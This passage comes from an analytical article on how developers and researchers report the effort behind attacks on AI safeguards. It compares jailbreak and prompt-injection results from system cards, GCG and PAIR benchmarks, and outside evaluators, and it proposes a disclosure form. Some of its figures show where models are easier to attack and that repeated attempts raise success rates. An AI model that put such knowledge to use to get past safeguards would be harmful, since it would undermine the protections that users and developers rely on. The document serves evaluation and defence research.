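
The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed its first guidance document in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly excludes red-team testing, its term for adversarial tests of safeguards, even when software runs the attack.

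One of its rules would still suit adaptive attacks. Under the guidance, evaluators who revise their prompts or scoring to get the best performance out of a model should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. An attacker who tunes prompts against a target does similar work for a different purpose, and a log of the changes would show readers much of the effort that went into finding the attack.

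The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more force. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducing an attack test requires knowing its budget, so the reproducibility requirement implies that someone must record it. However, none of the three requirements specifies a unit or a number of attempts, and a developer can make a test reproducible without publishing the details.

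Conference rules come closer to asking for discovery compute. The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asked authors to state the compute used for each experiment and whether the whole project had used more, for example in failed runs. Every submission had to include the checklist, but authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason. The checklist had no question about the number of attempts in an attack. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, sets out what developers should report about their dangerous-capability tests, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks, but it does not address attacks on safeguards.

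### What researchers propose

Nguyen and colleagues give the fullest list in an appendix to their study of jailbreak benchmarks. They call it a minimum record for reproduction. Much of it concerns things that a summary percentage leaves out:

- the text of every request and the reason for including it
- the target's exact version, numerical precision, system instructions and random seeds
- every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries
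- separate counts of target calls, prompt-writing calls, judge calls and gradient calculations
- the judge's version, instructions and threshold, and the code that extracts its scores
- who labelled responses by hand, and whether they knew which attack had produced them

The researchers also ask testers to repeat the complete procedure, because 100 responses from one run do not show how much results vary between runs. They do not claim that all these records exist for their own study. They did not repeat the full experiment, and they report no saved history of attempts for each request.

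Beyer and colleagues measured how much some of these seemingly minor details can change a result. They ran the gradient attack GCG against Llama-3.1-8B with several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The chat template in the table is the formatting that marks for the model where the user's message starts and ends.

| Chat template | System message | Numerical precision | ASR over many tries |
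|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's default | Yes | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's recommended version | Yes | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta's recommended version | Yes | 8-bit | 71% |
| Not specified | No | 16-bit | 47% |

The attack and the model are the same in every row. A developer who added the system message between two tests could mistake its effect on the attack success rate for that of a new defence, or mistake the defence's effect for that of the system message. The smaller gaps may partly reflect chance, but a tester can record all these settings with almost no effort.

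Beyer and colleagues also want testers to use a complete set of requests or a fixed, published selection from it. Papers have used as few as 40 requests, often without explaining how they chose them. A small selection saves the original researchers compute, but later researchers need more, because a fair comparison requires rerunning the older attacks on the new selection. For PAIR, that can take up to 60 responses per request from each of the target, the attacker model and the judge.

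A small selection leaves considerable uncertainty even if it is standard, yet Beyer and colleagues found that few papers on language-model safety report confidence intervals.

### What recent reports give

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example of useful disclosure. VentureBeat reports that the card breaks down prompt-injection results by type of environment, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on.

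For the graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. Readers can learn more from both figures than from either alone. If each independent attempt had the same 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. It took up to 200, which suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and only after many attempts in others. In about a fifth of scenarios, no attempt succeeded. A developer would respond differently to a few weak points than to a moderate weakness everywhere.

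The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, also includes adaptive attacks. Digital Applied (2026), a technology firm that reviewed the card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injections in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. As quoted, 0.41% could be either the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded or the share of all attempts that succeeded.

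If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, each scenario had an average of 0.82 successes. Those successes could all come from 0.41% of the scenarios, or from as many as 82% of them, with one success each. If every attempt had an equal and independent chance, about 56% of the scenarios would have had at least one success. A reader who cares about persistent attackers therefore needs to know what the percentage counts, even though 0.41% sounds reassuring under either meaning.

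Verbal descriptions leave out even more. In the card's summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on agents, although the coding figures differ by a factor of five. Both descriptions are defensible, because the rates are small and the summary covers several kinds of test, but readers need the numbers to judge the size of the improvement.

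Outside evaluators often measure effort in other units. Davies reports effort in expert hours for the UK AI Security Institute's attacks, and FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports it in dollars. The table lists these alongside Anthropic's tests.

| Test | Kind of attack | Effort reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface | Prompt injection | 1 attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
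| Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface | Prompt injection | 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Fable 5 on coding tasks | Adaptive prompt injection | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Injections optimised against an older model | 10 runs of each of 72 scenarios | 0% |
| Biological safeguards of a leading model | Jailbreaks by specialists | About 5 hours | Broken |
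| Grok 4.5 | Combinations of known techniques | $58 on average | Universal jailbreak found |

Fable 5 appears in two of these tests, since it was one of the three models in the auto mode trial. Its failure rate was 0.41% in the first test and zero in the auto mode trial. The difference may come from the attacks rather than from auto mode, because the first test used adaptive attacks and the second used attacks developed against an older model. Even when one company runs both tests, their results are comparable only if the budgets and methods match.

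Ratios cause the same difficulty. A summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That could mean 15 times fewer expert hours or 15 times fewer attempts, which would be different findings. Readers would need a record of calls, tokens and working time to convert either into FAR.AI's dollars.

### Reasons for withholding detail

The best reason to withhold detail is that it can help attackers, especially against open-weight models, which nobody can patch once people have downloaded them. A description of the technique may be nearly as useful to an attacker as a working prompt.

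Budget figures reveal much less, but an attacker could still learn from the Opus 4.6 results that a graphical interface is a better target than a restricted coding environment, and that it is worth trying again after a failure. But customers need this information to decide where to use the model, and an attacker who succeeds on 17.8% of first attempts would soon discover it anyway. A developer has a better case for delaying the figure until the fix is in place if the weakness is very hard to find.

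Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Publishing the compute per token would reveal roughly how many parameters a closed model uses. Developers can avoid this by giving the effort setting and the number of tokens instead. They can also publish the number of attempts and the hours spent on an attack without revealing anything about the model's design.

Keeping test material private can make a result more trustworthy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination, in which a model does better on a test because its training included the questions. Testers can do this and still disclose their budget. Trajectory Labs kept its auto mode scenarios from Anthropic, but readers could still learn how many scenarios and runs there were.

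Saving space is a weak reason for developers to leave out compute and search budgets. The Opus 4.6 card has 212 pages and the Fable 5 card has 319, so one more page per major test would add little to their length. Small research groups have a better reason, because keeping complete records takes time and storage. Software such as the AdversariaLLM toolbox removes much of that work by logging calls and compute as the attack runs.

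Companies may also worry that openness makes them look worse than their competitors, because a developer that reports only single attempts can publish a much lower attack success rate for the same model. News coverage can add to this problem. VentureBeat's headline about Claude Opus 4.8 used the success rate without safeguards, which was far higher than the rate with them. If all developers reported results at the same numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, the more open ones would no longer be at a disadvantage.

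A tester can publish the following without describing how an attack works:

- the broad type of attack, such as human, gradient-based or multi-turn
- whether the attacker adapted it to this target, and which model they developed it against
- attempts, calls, tokens, hours and money, including failed work
- the target's settings and which safeguards were on
- the judge's error rates and the number of goals
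- results at several budgets

The prompts, harmful responses and names of specific tricks can stay private. An outside evaluator with confidential access to them can check that the published counts are correct. Readers then have to trust that evaluator, but they get figures they can compare with other tests.

### A disclosure form

The form below combines these proposals with the budget measures used for Go. The Go column describes Wang and colleagues' cyclic attacker against the undefended KataGo, and the other column describes PAIR against Llama 2-7B in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues. "Not stated" means that the paper does not give the information.

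| Field | Cyclic attacker against KataGo | PAIR against Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Target version | 40-block network, without the passing rule | Llama 2-7B run through Ollama; precision not stated |
| Target's settings | 4,096 visits per move, one search thread | Temperature 0.8, top-k 40, top-p 0.9, seed 0, context of 2,048 tokens; system prompt not stated |
| Target's compute | About $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per move, before savings from the cache | Not stated |
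| Attacker's access | Can run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights | Sends prompts and reads responses |
| Attacker's settings | 600 visits per move; models KataGo as a player without search | Three streams of up to three rounds; Vicuna-13B revises the prompts |
| Attacker's compute | About $1.0 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs per move | Not stated |
| Discovery compute | 2,223 V100 GPU-days | Not stated |
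| Abandoned runs and tuning | Total not stated | Not stated |
| Units and conversions | FLOPs per network evaluation; exchange rates between processors | Responses only; token counts not stated |
| Attempts and target calls | One game per attempt | Up to nine target responses per goal, three of them submitted; average number used not stated |
| Stopping rule | Each game ends under the rules of Go | Streams can stop early; the score that stops them is not stated |
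| Judge | Computer scoring of the final board | Qwen3-30B with a threshold of 0.5, also used to guide the attack; error rates not stated |
| Sample size | 1,000 games | 50 goals, all listed |
| Result | 97.3% | 8% |
| 95% interval | 96% to 98% | Not stated; 2% to 19% from the published counts |
| Baseline or check | The attacker loses to human amateurs | Unmodified request: 0% with one response; result with nine not stated |
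| Budget curve | 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at 1 million, 72% at 10 million | Not stated |

The Go column is more complete partly because its test is simpler. The program counts its own visits, and the rules determine the winner. The language-model result depends much more on the judge. PAIR succeeded on 4 of the 50 goals when judged by Qwen3-30B, 30 by a trained classifier, and 44 by keyword matching. A form with only one line for the result should include the judge's name beside it.

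The missing baseline matters most for judging PAIR. In the same paper's experiment with unmodified requests, 50% of the goals had at least one success after 100 responses. On average, nine responses chosen at random from each set of 100 would include a success on between 4.5% and 50% of the goals. PAIR's 8% lies within that range, so it is unclear whether the attack did better or worse than repeating the request. If the researchers published the number of successes for each goal, anyone could calculate the baseline without sending another prompt.

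The seed entry also needs explanation. The paper lists a seed of 0 and states that the repeated-request experiment kept the benchmark's other generation settings. A fixed seed normally makes a local model give the same answer to the same prompt, but the responses must have varied, because requesting 100 responses succeeded on many goals where requesting one had failed. The software may have ignored the seed or changed it between calls. With a log of the seed for each response, anyone repeating the test could tell which happened.
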